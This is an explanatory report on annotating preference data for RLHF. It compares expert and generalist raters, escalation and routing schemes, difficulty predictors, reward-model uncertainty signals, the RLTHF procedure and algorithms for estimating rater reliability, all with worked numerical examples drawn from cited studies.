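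If the expert is always right, escalation produces 86 correct labels in 100, compared with 76 from a single generalist. Subject routing would produce 92 by sending all 20 drug pairs straight to the pharmacist and each everyday pair to one generalist. It would take 20 expert judgments, about as many as escalation, and 80 generalist judgments instead of 200. This assumes the developer already knows that drug questions are the problem.

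Adding generalists helps only slowly. With three generalists and a rule that sends every non-unanimous vote to the expert, about 10 drug pairs still pass with the wrong label, and the expert's load rises from 21 pairs to 31. These results occur because generalists are wrong more often than right on the drug pairs. If they were guessing, two votes would split half the time and the expert would see half the drug pairs.

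Splits are also a poor filter because many of them don't need an expert. Errors in the answers contributed to only a minority of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled, so an expert who receives every split will spend much of their time on matters of length and taste.

Disagreements between raters may be settled by more generalists rather than by an expert. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three raters and added two more from the same generalist pool if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average of 3.41 raters per sample implies that this happened to about a fifth of the samples. The extra raters could outvote a careless rater, but they were no better qualified to spot a subtle difference that the first three had missed.

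Researchers also resolve disagreements in other ways. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers report their use of raters, has categories for expert adjudication, a third rater who breaks ties, majority vote, discussion until consensus, votes weighted by reliability, and keeping the full distribution of labels.

Companies that sell rating services tend to recommend sending disputed comparisons to a more senior or expert reviewer. Digital Divide Data's *How Do You Scale RLHF Data Annotation Without Corrupting the Reward Signal?* proposes three to five raters for high-stakes pairs, with a senior reviewer or small expert panel to decide the contested ones. Each decision is then added to the guidelines so that later raters can settle similar cases themselves. HumanSignal's *Why some training data needs subject-matter experts, not annotators* adds that the adjudicator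 should see the earlier judgments and the reasons for them. These suggestions are sensible, but both companies have a commercial interest in them, and neither reports a measured improvement in accuracy from its process. It is also unclear what "senior" means, since a reviewer who knows the guidelines very well may still know nothing about a specialist subject such as pharmacology.

### Expert review of a sample

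Developers can find out what escalation misses by reviewing a random sample of the labels on which generalists agreed. Suppose a developer runs escalation on 10,000 pairs in the same proportions as before. The generalists agree on 7,920 pairs and are wrong on 1,360 of those. Experts then review a random 5 per cent of those 7,920 pairs, or 396, without seeing the generalists' labels.

They would find about 68 errors. Correcting these would do little for the dataset, since nearly 1,300 would remain, but the sample would usefully show where errors are concentrated. In it, 64 of 68 drug pairs would have the wrong label, compared with 4 of 328 everyday pairs. The developer would learn that drug questions need a pharmacist from the start, and could have the earlier ones rated again.

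Random samples tend to miss rare subjects. If the generalists had agreed on only ten drug pairs in the batch, a 5 per cent sample would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Reviewers also need to know the subjects they are checking, and a pharmacist who reviews a random sample will get code and tax questions. Reviewers who can see the existing label may be inclined to accept it.

A developer can review everything instead, though this takes much more labour. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *HelpSteer* that Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews on top of automated checks. They don't describe the reviewers' qualifications, so these reviews may be evidence only of care in applying the guidelines.

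### How raters qualify and stay in the pool

A credential shows that a rater once learned a subject, but most entry tests check whether the rater can apply the guidelines. The roughly 200 raters for HelpSteer completed preliminary assignments, including an assessment of their English, and then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, 12 candidates took a test on telling similar-looking categories apart, and the eight who scored above 60 per cent were hired. Subject experts and well-read generalists could both pass tests like these.

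Once work begins, developers can mix in test questions with known answers, which raters can't tell apart from the other items. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), where raters judged single arguments and pairs of arguments, these questions made up at least a fifth of each rater's judgments. Raters who failed more than a set share of them, for example 20 per cent, were removed from the task, and the researchers ignored all their judgments.

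How well this works depends on how many test items each rater has answered. Suppose raters are removed if they get more than 20 per cent wrong. After 20 items, when five errors mean removal, a rater who errs 10 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of being removed, and one who errs 30 per cent of the time has about a 76 per cent chance. After only five items, when two errors mean removal, those chances are about 8 per cent and 47 per cent.

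Test items also have to resemble the comparisons that matter. A generalist's accuracy on birthday invitations does not show whether they can judge answers about drug interactions. For specialised subjects, someone with the right knowledge has to write the answer key. HumanSignal recommends doing this before collection begins and comparing the rater pool's accuracy on those items with its agreement. High agreement with low accuracy means that the task needs experts. HumanSignal sells expert recruitment, but its reasoning is sound. On the hypothetical drug pairs, the generalists would agree 68 per cent of the time but choose the correct answer only 20 per cent of the time.

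Calibration is the repeated work of keeping raters on the same standard. Digital Divide Data describes a routine in which raters label a shared set of items, compare their results with a reference, and discuss the differences until the guidelines are clear. This should reduce disagreements caused by different readings of the instructions. It can't give raters knowledge they lack, and if the reference is wrong, raters will learn the error.

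The rule for removing raters matters most for experts in a mixed pool, because an expert may disagree with the majority for good reason. Two recent datasets outside RLHF use signals that don't depend on disagreement alone. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset on the appeal of images, compared raters' scores with their own earlier scores for the same image, checked for raters who scored nearly everything the same, and removed 16 of 145 people. *PhyGround* (2026), a dataset of ratings of generated videos, removed people only if several warning signs coincided, such as scores far from other raters' and never having pressed play. Under either rule, a careful rater who disagreed with the majority would have a reasonable chance of staying.

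### What developers disclose

The HelpSteer3 papers give the entry requirements, the countries and the total number of raters, but not how many applicants failed, how the contractors verified degrees and work experience, or how many raters each pool had. This is still much more than NVIDIA's researchers could find out about some other models. In 2024, Wang and colleagues complained that Meta had disclosed little about its preference data beyond the quantity, which was more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 and 10 million samples, including written examples, for Llama 3.

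Wang and colleagues use hiring as evidence of other developers' use of experts. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists in 2025, directly or through contractors, despite having the strongest models, and infer that specialist labels remain valuable. The hiring does show that these companies expected a benefit, but not how large the benefit was or whether the specialists were comparing answers or doing other work.

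Research papers often leave out who the raters were, too. HumanSignal says it read 24 papers on preference data in full and found that only six recorded who made the judgments. Without that information, researchers can't compare the expert and generalist judgments in a dataset.

### The turn to specialists

The best-known sign of a shift toward specialists came from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. On 12 September 2025, the company laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider's account of internal messages. xAI uses the term "AI tutors" for people who produce and label training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company cut a third of the team and that staff had taken skills tests shortly beforehand to determine their future roles. The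 company said on X that its specialist tutors were "adding huge value" and that it would increase their number tenfold, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

This is xAI's own account of its decision, and the company published no comparison of the two groups' labels. In March 2026 xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts for its annotation teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). But by June it had paused hiring specialists, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

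Demand elsewhere has grown quickly. Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, had annualised gross revenue of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. Mercor says it accepts 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, whom an AI system interviews by video. The low acceptance rate may reflect the number of people looking for work more than the accuracy of those accepted.

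Much of this work is no longer preference comparison. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a report based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes professionals who write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Other workers use the rubrics to grade answers. This also saves expert time, since one rubric can be used to grade many answers, but it works only if the expert foresees the errors those answers will contain.

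The same report describes time pressure that could make a rater's credentials less valuable. Workers said that time limits shrank as projects went on and that people who fell behind lost their places. A retail specialist whose time limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help write her tasks, which the data companies forbid. The client would have paid for expert work that was done partly by a chatbot.

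## Can hard comparisons be recognised before anyone has rated them?

Escalation misses the pairs that every generalist gets wrong, and subject routing works only if someone has named the difficult subjects in advance. A difficulty predictor might avoid both problems. It is a model that takes a comparison no one has rated yet and estimates how difficult raters will find it.

### What a predictor learns and how to score it

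The predictor takes the prompt, the two answers and sometimes numbers from another model, such as a reward model's scores. It gives each comparison a single number, and the developer sends the comparisons with the highest numbers to experts. To build the predictor, the developer has to choose an outcome to predict and needs past comparisons for which that outcome is known.

That choice largely decides which comparisons experts will see. A predictor trained on past splits between raters will give a high score to the gold or silver necklace question, where careful raters have different preferences. It may give a low score to the simvastatin question, because most generalists agree on the wrong answer. A predictor trained on generalists' errors would suit routing better, but finding those errors first takes expert labels on at least a sample of pairs.

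Researchers usually score such predictors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hard comparison gets a higher score than a randomly chosen easy one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two hard comparisons score 0.9 and 0.4, and three easy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hard comparison scores higher in five of the six possible hard-easy matches, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

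Suppose a batch of 100 pairs contains 20 hard ones and an expert has time for 20 pairs. If the developer picks at random, the expert will see about four of the hard ones. If the developer picks by score, the expert will see about five with an AUC of 0.58 and about ten with an AUC of 0.78, assuming the scores of hard and easy pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

### A precedent from biomedical text

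In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict difficulty, then paid experts to redo the hardest items. The task was to mark spans of text, not to choose between answers. Crowd workers had highlighted the words describing participants, interventions and outcomes in 4,741 abstracts of randomised medical trials. Medical experts had done the same for a separate 191 abstracts, and the researchers treated the experts' highlights as correct.

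They defined a sentence's difficulty by how poorly the crowd workers' highlights matched the experts', using a word-by-word correlation. A sentence that neither group highlighted was rated as easy as possible, and one that only one group highlighted was rated as hard as possible. This measures crowd error rather than crowd disagreement, so a sentence that every crowd worker got wrong in the same way would still count as hard.

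The 4,741 training abstracts had no expert highlights, so the team used highlights from a tagging program instead. They trained the program on nine-tenths of the crowd-labelled abstracts at a time and had it highlight the remaining tenth. On the 191 abstracts where they could check this method, the resulting difficulty scores correlated with the expert-based ones at 0.57 to 0.71. But the program had learned from crowd labels, so it may have repeated some of the crowd's consistent mistakes and made the affected sentences look easy.

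Difficulty scores were only loosely related to agreement among the crowd workers, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.34. A predictor of splits would therefore have picked out rather different sentences. The team's own predictor combined a general-purpose sentence encoder with a network trained for the task. Its estimates correlated with the difficulty scores at 0.55 for participants, 0.60 for interventions and 0.62 for outcomes. (These are correlations, so they are not comparable with AUCs.)

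The team tested routing on interventions only. For $3,000, they had five people with advanced medical training re-annotate the 1,000 abstracts with the most hard sentences and another 1,000 chosen at random. About 250 abstracts were in both sets, and one expert read each abstract. They then trained the tagging program on different mixtures of labels and compared its highlights with those in the 191 expert-marked abstracts. Below, precision is the percentage of the program's highlights that were right, recall is the percentage of the right highlights that it found, and F1 combines the two.

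| Labels used for training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random abstracts, crowd | 78.6 | 49.2 | 60.5 |
| 1,000 random abstracts, expert | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| 1,000 hardest abstracts, crowd | 83.7 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
| 1,000 hardest abstracts, expert | 68.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| All abstracts, crowd only | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| All abstracts, with experts on the random 1,000 | 85.1 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
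| All abstracts, with experts on the hardest 1,000 | 83.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |

Replacing crowd labels with expert ones raised F1 by about 8 points on the hardest abstracts and by 6.5 points on randomly chosen ones. The gain came from recall, because crowd workers often missed words they should have highlighted, though they seldom highlighted wrong ones. Yang and colleagues attributed the omissions to a lack of medical knowledge.

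The last three rows are the most relevant to routing. Compared with crowd labels alone, expert labels on random abstracts added 3 points and expert labels on the hardest abstracts added 5. On these figures, about three-fifths of the gain came from using experts and the rest from giving them the hardest abstracts. Having experts redo the 600 hardest abstracts also gave about the same result as having them redo 1,000 random ones. Yang and colleagues give no margin of error for these comparisons, so the two-point advantage of routing is less certain than the larger gap between expert and crowd labels.

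The study shows that routing by predicted difficulty can work, but the method suits marking spans better than comparing answers. The hard sentences tended to have complicated structure and a lot of jargon, which a program can detect, but the dangerous answer about simvastatin has no such cues.

### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

Free-text answers have proved much harder to sort. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed data from OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer medical questions. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a written criterion. Each of the 29,511 cases combines a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94 per cent of the cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases.

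Everyone in this dataset is an expert, so it can't show where generalists go wrong, but it does show that the text of a case reveals little about whether its judges will agree. Borgohain and Mariathas first tried to predict splits from five surface features, including the length of the answer, how much the criterion relied on value judgments, and the number of physicians on the case, and got an AUC of 0.58. A larger panel is more likely to split regardless of the text, so the text alone may predict splits slightly less well.

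They then tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Predictors based on embeddings of the whole case did no better than guessing (AUC 0.485). The average embeddings of disputed and undisputed cases were almost identical.

No predictor could have reached an AUC of 1 on these data, because whether two physicians split is partly luck. Suppose half the cases had a 45 per cent chance of a split and the other half had none, which would produce the observed rate of 22.5 per cent. A predictor that could identify which cases were which would have an AUC of only 0.82, though that is still well above 0.58.

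The subject of the question was also a poor predictor of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas used a language model to sort the questions into 26 medical specialties. Disagreement varied slightly across specialties, but no two differed reliably after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. A developer who routed questions by specialty would not have found the disputed cases.

Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. In a separate group process, physicians had tagged 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty in the question. Physicians split on 28.0 per cent of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty, so the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4 per cent, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

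An expert often can't make up for missing context. A pharmacist who doesn't know which other drugs a patient takes lacks the same information as a generalist, so the developer would do better to rewrite the prompt or drop it. The tags explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. They also came from physicians, so a developer would need a cheaper way to produce them before using them for triage.

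Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physician identity explained 2.4 per cent of the variance in the labels, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The criterion explained 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent was specific to the case. That remainder includes any tendency of particular physicians to judge particular kinds of case differently, so it may still matter which physician judges which case.

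They found no effect on disagreement when a physician's specialty matched the case, but the test was weak because they had no record of specialties and inferred them from the cases each physician had judged. On average, the inferred specialty accounted for only 42 per cent of a physician's cases, so many of the matches may have been wrong.

### Why photographs of the retina may be easier to sort

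Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, predicted disagreement among doctors with an AUC of 0.78. The doctors graded photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale, from no diabetic eye disease to the most advanced form. The researchers calculated the chance that two random draws from a photograph's grades would differ, and trained a network to distinguish photographs with a high chance of disagreement from those with a low chance.

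They compared this with a two-step method, in which a program first predicts the grade and the researchers then treat a spread-out prediction as a sign of disagreement. The best version of that method reached 0.77, so the difference was small, but the reason for it also matters for reward models. A model can be unsure about a case that the people judging it find easy. Suppose two patients' photographs look the same, but the doctors also see each patient's medical history and would all grade one patient 1 and the other 3. A program that sees only the photographs would predict 1 or 3 with equal probability for each patient. The two-step method would treat that as a sign of disagreement, although the doctors would agree about both patients.

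Raghu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the routing problem. Three doctors separately graded each photograph in a small extra set, then agreed on a final grade through discussion. The best predictor had an AUC of 0.81 for identifying photographs on which the majority of individual grades differed from the final grade. The AUC was 0.85 among photographs that the majority had graded as free of disease. So a predictor trained only on disagreements between graders can sometimes find errors that most graders share, presumably because the same features of a photograph cause both.

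Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the structure of the task explains why their AUC was so much lower. Raters answer the same question about every retinal photograph, on the same scale, so a network can learn from many examples what a borderline retina looks like. In HealthBench the question changes from case to case, and the difficulty may depend on how one particular answer relates to one particular criterion. Preference comparisons are more like HealthBench. A dataset may contain only a handful of pairs about simvastatin, and knowing that a question is about drugs is not enough to predict whether the difference between the two answers is hard to spot.

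Some of the gap may come from the methods instead. Raghu and colleagues trained an image network on retinal photographs, while Borgohain and Mariathas fitted simple regressions to embeddings from a general-purpose model. A language model trained specifically to predict disagreement might do better than 0.58.

### Doubt measured inside reward models

A developer who already has a reward model can use its scores to look for hard pairs. The simplest signal is the margin, the gap between the scores of the two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin near zero corresponds to a predicted near-even split among raters, so a small margin might indicate a hard pair.

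Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward-model margins identified the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had strongly opposed preferences. In eight tests with several reward models, the AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The models tended to favour one answer about as firmly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

Models that predict a spread of opinion did better. Zhang and colleagues trained one kind to predict the average and variance of each answer's score, and counted a pair as contested if the averages were close and the variances large. This gave an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another kind predicted how likely raters were to give an answer each score from one to five, and treated an answer as divisive if both a one and a five were likely. It reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Such models learn best from data with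 several votes per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such public datasets, including HelpSteer3. Even a perfect detector of contested pairs, though, would send experts many questions like the necklace one.

Another sign of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of several reward models. Their scores should be similar when the training data includes plenty of similar pairs and differ when it includes few. Disagreement should therefore help distinguish a lack of training data, which more labels can fix, from ordinary variation among raters, which they can't.

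In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models only weakly predicted error on people's choices between summaries. Each model had a different random final layer and was trained on a random half of the data. To measure error precisely, they treated the predictions of a model trained on the full dataset as the truth. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. In a separate test with real human labels, they used the ensemble to choose training pairs, and the reward model trained on them was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

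Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started as copies of one language model. Their models were also small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of newer methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, reports that model size and starting point have the largest effect on results. It suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned to score answers. A current ensemble might therefore do better than 0.36.

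The way raters read a comparison can also give some indication of whether it is hard. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that long or looping paths through the text were associated with disagreement between raters, while re-reading was associated with agreement. A developer would have this information only after someone had started rating, so it could help them decide whether to get a second opinion but not whom to ask first.

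### RLTHF and the claim of 6 to 7 per cent

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to decide which pairs people should judge. RLTHF stands for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", and the procedure repeats a cycle:

1. A general language model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair. This happens only once.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.
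3. Labels with strong support stand. Where the scores flatly contradict a label, the procedure reverses it without asking anyone. People judge pairs from just above that group, where the scores give little support to the label.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the well-supported machine labels. They then rank the pairs again.

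Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on Anthropic's early data on helpful and harmless answers and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4o's labels alone gave an accuracy of 74.7 per cent on the Anthropic data and 78.8 per cent on the summaries. Adding human labels for 6 per cent of the Anthropic pairs raised accuracy to 89.6 per cent, and adding them for 7 per cent of the summary pairs raised it to 88.0 per cent. The same number of human labels on random pairs produced less than a fifth of the improvement. They conclude that RLTHF matches full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the effort.

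That conclusion depends on what counted as a human label. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from existing datasets, without collecting new judgments, and altered them before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that its scores contradicted. This changed 25 per cent of the labels in the Anthropic data and 20 per cent of those in the summaries. They then treated the altered labels as correct in all their experiments. The 6 to 7 per cent therefore leaves out the full set of human judgments used to produce those labels.

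Xu and colleagues altered the labels because public datasets contain many errors, which tend to occur in the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. They offer some evidence that the changes helped. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging, a model trained on the altered Anthropic labels beat a baseline 55.7 per cent of the time, against 51.0 per cent with the original labels. For the summaries, the figures were 60.2 and 59.4 per cent. But the changes also made the reference labels easier for a reward model to learn, which favours RLTHF because it is built around one. Altering labels can also discard well-informed judgments along with careless ones, as can filters that drop outlying votes.

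The experiment does support the narrower claim that a reward model's scores can locate an AI labeller's mistakes far more efficiently than random checks when a reward model can learn the standard. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' poor results for margins. They tested whether a small gap predicts that people will disagree, whereas RLTHF starts from a label and checks whether the scores support it. Neither dataset used expert raters, so the experiment doesn't test whether the procedure finds pairs that need specialist knowledge.

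### When the model is confident and wrong

All of these signals depend on the model being unsure about the pairs that need an expert. But a reward model learns from its raters, and if most of them made the same mistake, it can learn that mistake with confidence. The best-fitting score gaps for four kinds of pair show what happens to a developer who sends the smallest gaps to experts first:

| Pair | Generalists who pick the better answer | Size of the score gap | Higher score goes to |
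|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 50% (no real difference) | 0 | Neither |
| Drug question | 20% | 1.4 | Worse answer |
| Party invitation | 90% | 2.2 | Better answer |
| Drug question with a very convincing falsehood | 5% | 2.9 | Worse answer |

The near tie goes to the expert first and the very convincing falsehood goes last, after the party invitation, because an expert is less likely to see an answer the more generalists it fools.

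An ensemble doesn't solve this problem. If its members all learn from the same votes, they will all learn to prefer the reassuring answer, and more votes of the same kind will only make them agree more. RLTHF has a similar weakness. If GPT-4o consistently preferred fluent but false drug advice, the reward model would learn to support those labels strongly, and they would pass into the next round as reliable. People do check a sample of the well-supported labels, but the sample is less than 0.1 per cent of the data and is meant to catch broad misunderstandings of the task.

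Researchers can measure how often a reward model is confidently wrong if they have reliable labels. *RewardUQ* defines a "confident false" rate, the share of pairs on which a model gives the higher score to the answer that raters rejected and the plausible ranges for the two scores don't overlap. If those raters were generalists who wrongly preferred the reassuring answer, a reward model that confidently agreed with them would count as right.

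None of these studies tests whether a predictor can find preference comparisons that generalists agree on and get wrong. A developer could test this by training a predictor on the errors that experts find when they review a random sample of labels. The sample has to include many pairs whose labels the reward model predicts with high confidence. The predictor will still have little basis for predicting errors on subjects too rare to appear in the sample.

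## Can an algorithm learn which rater to ask?

A developer who can predict which comparisons need a better rater still has to choose that rater. Developers usually decide in advance by matching raters' credentials to subjects. Some researchers have instead tried using an algorithm that estimates each rater's skill and chooses a rater for each comparison. These methods do well in simulations, where the raters are computer programs of known skill. Estimating the skill of real people is much harder, especially on questions that most raters get wrong.

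### The beta model of a rater's reliability

The usual model adds one number to the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have true scores r_A and r_B, a rater with reliability β (beta) picks A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r_A − r_B))

Suppose A is better by one point. A rater with a β of 0.2 picks it 55 per cent of the time, and a rater with a β of 3 picks it 95 per cent of the time. If A is better by three points, those figures rise to 65 per cent and more than 99.9 per cent. A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, and a rater with a negative β picks the worse answer more often than not.

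In the model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in quality between the answers grows. That is plausible for two party invitations, but not for the simvastatin question, where one answer is far better and only 20 per cent of the hypothetical generalists pick it. Only a negative β can reproduce that figure. The main papers on choosing raters keep β at zero or above, so their simulations include no rater who picks a fluent but false answer more than half the time.

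### What perfect routing would be worth

A single β for each rater is too crude for routing, since a pharmacist may know nothing about tax. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) therefore made β depend on the comparison as well as the rater. It simulated four raters, each reliable near their own speciality and close to guessing far from it. The raters compared short clips of simulated movement from two standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Their choices were used to train a reward model, which then guided the training of an agent on each task. The table gives the final reward, out of about 1,000, averaged over five runs.

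| How the algorithm chose the rater | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| Highest β for that comparison | 756 | 890 |

The gain in walking is large compared with the variation between runs. In pole balancing, the standard deviation was more than 330 under both methods and there were only five runs, so some of the gain may be luck.

Some comparisons fell outside every rater's speciality because the two clips came from different areas. A text pipeline could have the same problem if a question about medical tests at work received one legal answer and one medical answer. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs of similar clips, which raised the walking reward to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing reward to 580. Favouring similar pairs on which several reward models also disagreed gave rewards of 939 for walking and 794 for pole-balancing.

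The algorithm had access to each simulated rater's true β, which no developer has for real people. The experiment therefore estimates the value of perfect routing among these four raters. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge this and leave estimating β to later work.

### When a less reliable rater is more informative

The most reliable rater isn't always the best one to ask, according to *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), where "teachers" is the field's term for raters. If A is slightly better than B, a perfect rater always picks A, which shows that A is better but not by how much. The choices of a rater who sometimes makes mistakes also indicate the size of the gap, because mistakes are more frequent when the gap is small.

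The information that one vote gives about the size of the gap is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better answer. For a gap of one point:

| β | Chance of picking the better answer | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

However much two answers differ in quality, the most informative rater is one who picks the better one about 92 per cent of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a related result and conclude that developers should not rely only on lawyers to compare answers about law.

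That conclusion depends heavily on the beta model. A non-lawyer who believes a confident misstatement of the law may err most often where the gap between answers is largest, and the algorithm would treat those errors as evidence that the answers are close. Developers can also ask raters to grade the size of the gap, with options such as "much better". An expert can give that grade in a single vote, so the argument is a weak reason to send hidden differences to generalists.

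### Active teacher selection

An algorithm can also decide when a rater's opinion is worth having. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study this in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, using what they call a hidden-utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and sees the payoff from each choice. In the hidden-utility version, the algorithm either takes an option and earns a payoff it can't see, or pays a rater to compare two items, at each step.

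The main example is a program that recommends conferences to a student. There are three types of paper, worth, for example, 8, 5 and 1 to the student, and each conference offers a different mix. The program can consult three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. It knows those values but has to infer what each type of paper is worth and what each conference offers. It assigns a probability to each possible combination, updates the probabilities after every observation, and simulates possible futures before each choice.

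Freedman and colleagues ran this on 20 versions of the problem, 25 times each. When the program could choose the professor, it earned more and estimated the papers' values more accurately than when it got a professor at random. With random professors, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

But the contrast between these professors is extreme. The one with a β of 0 guesses, and the one with a β of 0.01 prefers a paper worth 8 to a paper worth 1 only 52 per cent of the time. Choosing at random therefore wastes about two questions in three. The result is weak evidence of what a developer would gain by choosing between a generalist who is right 70 per cent of the time and an expert who is right 90 per cent.

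Freedman and colleagues also suggest that the noisy professor could help determine whether a type of paper is worth 8 or 6. With a β of 0.01, this would take roughly 40,000 answers, but each run had 1,000 steps.

They do offer a way to estimate β. If a rater picks the worse of two items with probability P, then ln(1/P − 1) equals β times the gap. This is 2.20 for a rater who errs 10 per cent of the time and 0.85 for one who errs 30 per cent, so the first rater's β is about 2.6 times the second's. But the method requires someone to know which item is worse, and it needs many votes from each rater on the same pair. Real people would remember their earlier answer. In simulation, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the highest β is 1.

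### Choosing the question and the rater together

Liu and colleagues give each rater a separate β for each topic, then choose the comparison and the rater in one step. For every available pair of comparison and rater, their algorithm calculates how much a vote would reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. It requests the vote with the largest reduction, updates the model and repeats.

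They tested this on 20 simulated raters and five topics, with enough budget for 1,000 votes from 10,000 candidate comparisons. These are the errors in the estimated reward model:

| What the algorithm chose | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (comparison and rater both random) | 3.30 |
| Rater only | 2.16 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 |
| Both | 1.25 |

Choosing the comparison helped more than choosing the rater, even though the algorithm knew every rater's true β.

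Liu and colleagues then used PRISM, a public dataset that records who gave each rating. They sorted raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each combination. They trained reward models on up to 5,000 selected votes and had the models pick the best of two to four answers. When the algorithm selected votes in batches of 50, the picked answers averaged a human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for random selection. With batches of 100, the scores were 69.8 and 69.3. When the algorithm chose only the rater, the score was 0.6 points above random selection with batches of 50 and 0.2 points below it with batches of 100.

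These small gains are weak evidence about expertise. The groups were not made up of specialists, and a low β may reflect unusual tastes instead of poor judgment. To make the estimates possible, Liu and colleagues also set every group's β to 1 on one topic, which assumes that all groups are equally reliable there. They describe the votes as following their own β formula, so it is unclear whether the algorithm received people's actual choices.

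### Estimating skill without an answer key

Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating raters' error rates from their votes alone in 1979. It needs several raters to judge the same items. The full version estimates how often each rater mistakes each label for each other label. For preference comparisons, where the order of A and B is arbitrary, one accuracy per rater is enough:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
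2. Calculate how often each rater matches the provisional answers.
3. Use those accuracies to recalculate the probability that each answer is the better one, giving more weight to more accurate raters.
4. Recalculate the accuracies from those probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose three raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| Votes | Pairs | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 39 | 97% chance that they are right |
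| Rater 1 disagrees with the others | 15 | 72% chance that rater 1 is right |
| Rater 2 disagrees with the others | 19 | 15% chance that rater 2 is right |
| Rater 3 disagrees with the others | 27 | 7% chance that rater 3 is right |

At first, the raters match the majority on 85, 81 and 73 per cent of pairs. After many repetitions, their estimated accuracies settle at 90, 70 and 60 per cent. These estimates are based on how often the raters agree with each other. Rater 1 agrees with rater 2 on 66 pairs and with rater 3 on 58, while raters 2 and 3 agree on only 54. If the estimates are correct, the method labels 90 pairs correctly, compared with 83 for a majority vote, because it uses rater 1's label even when the other two both disagree with rater 1.

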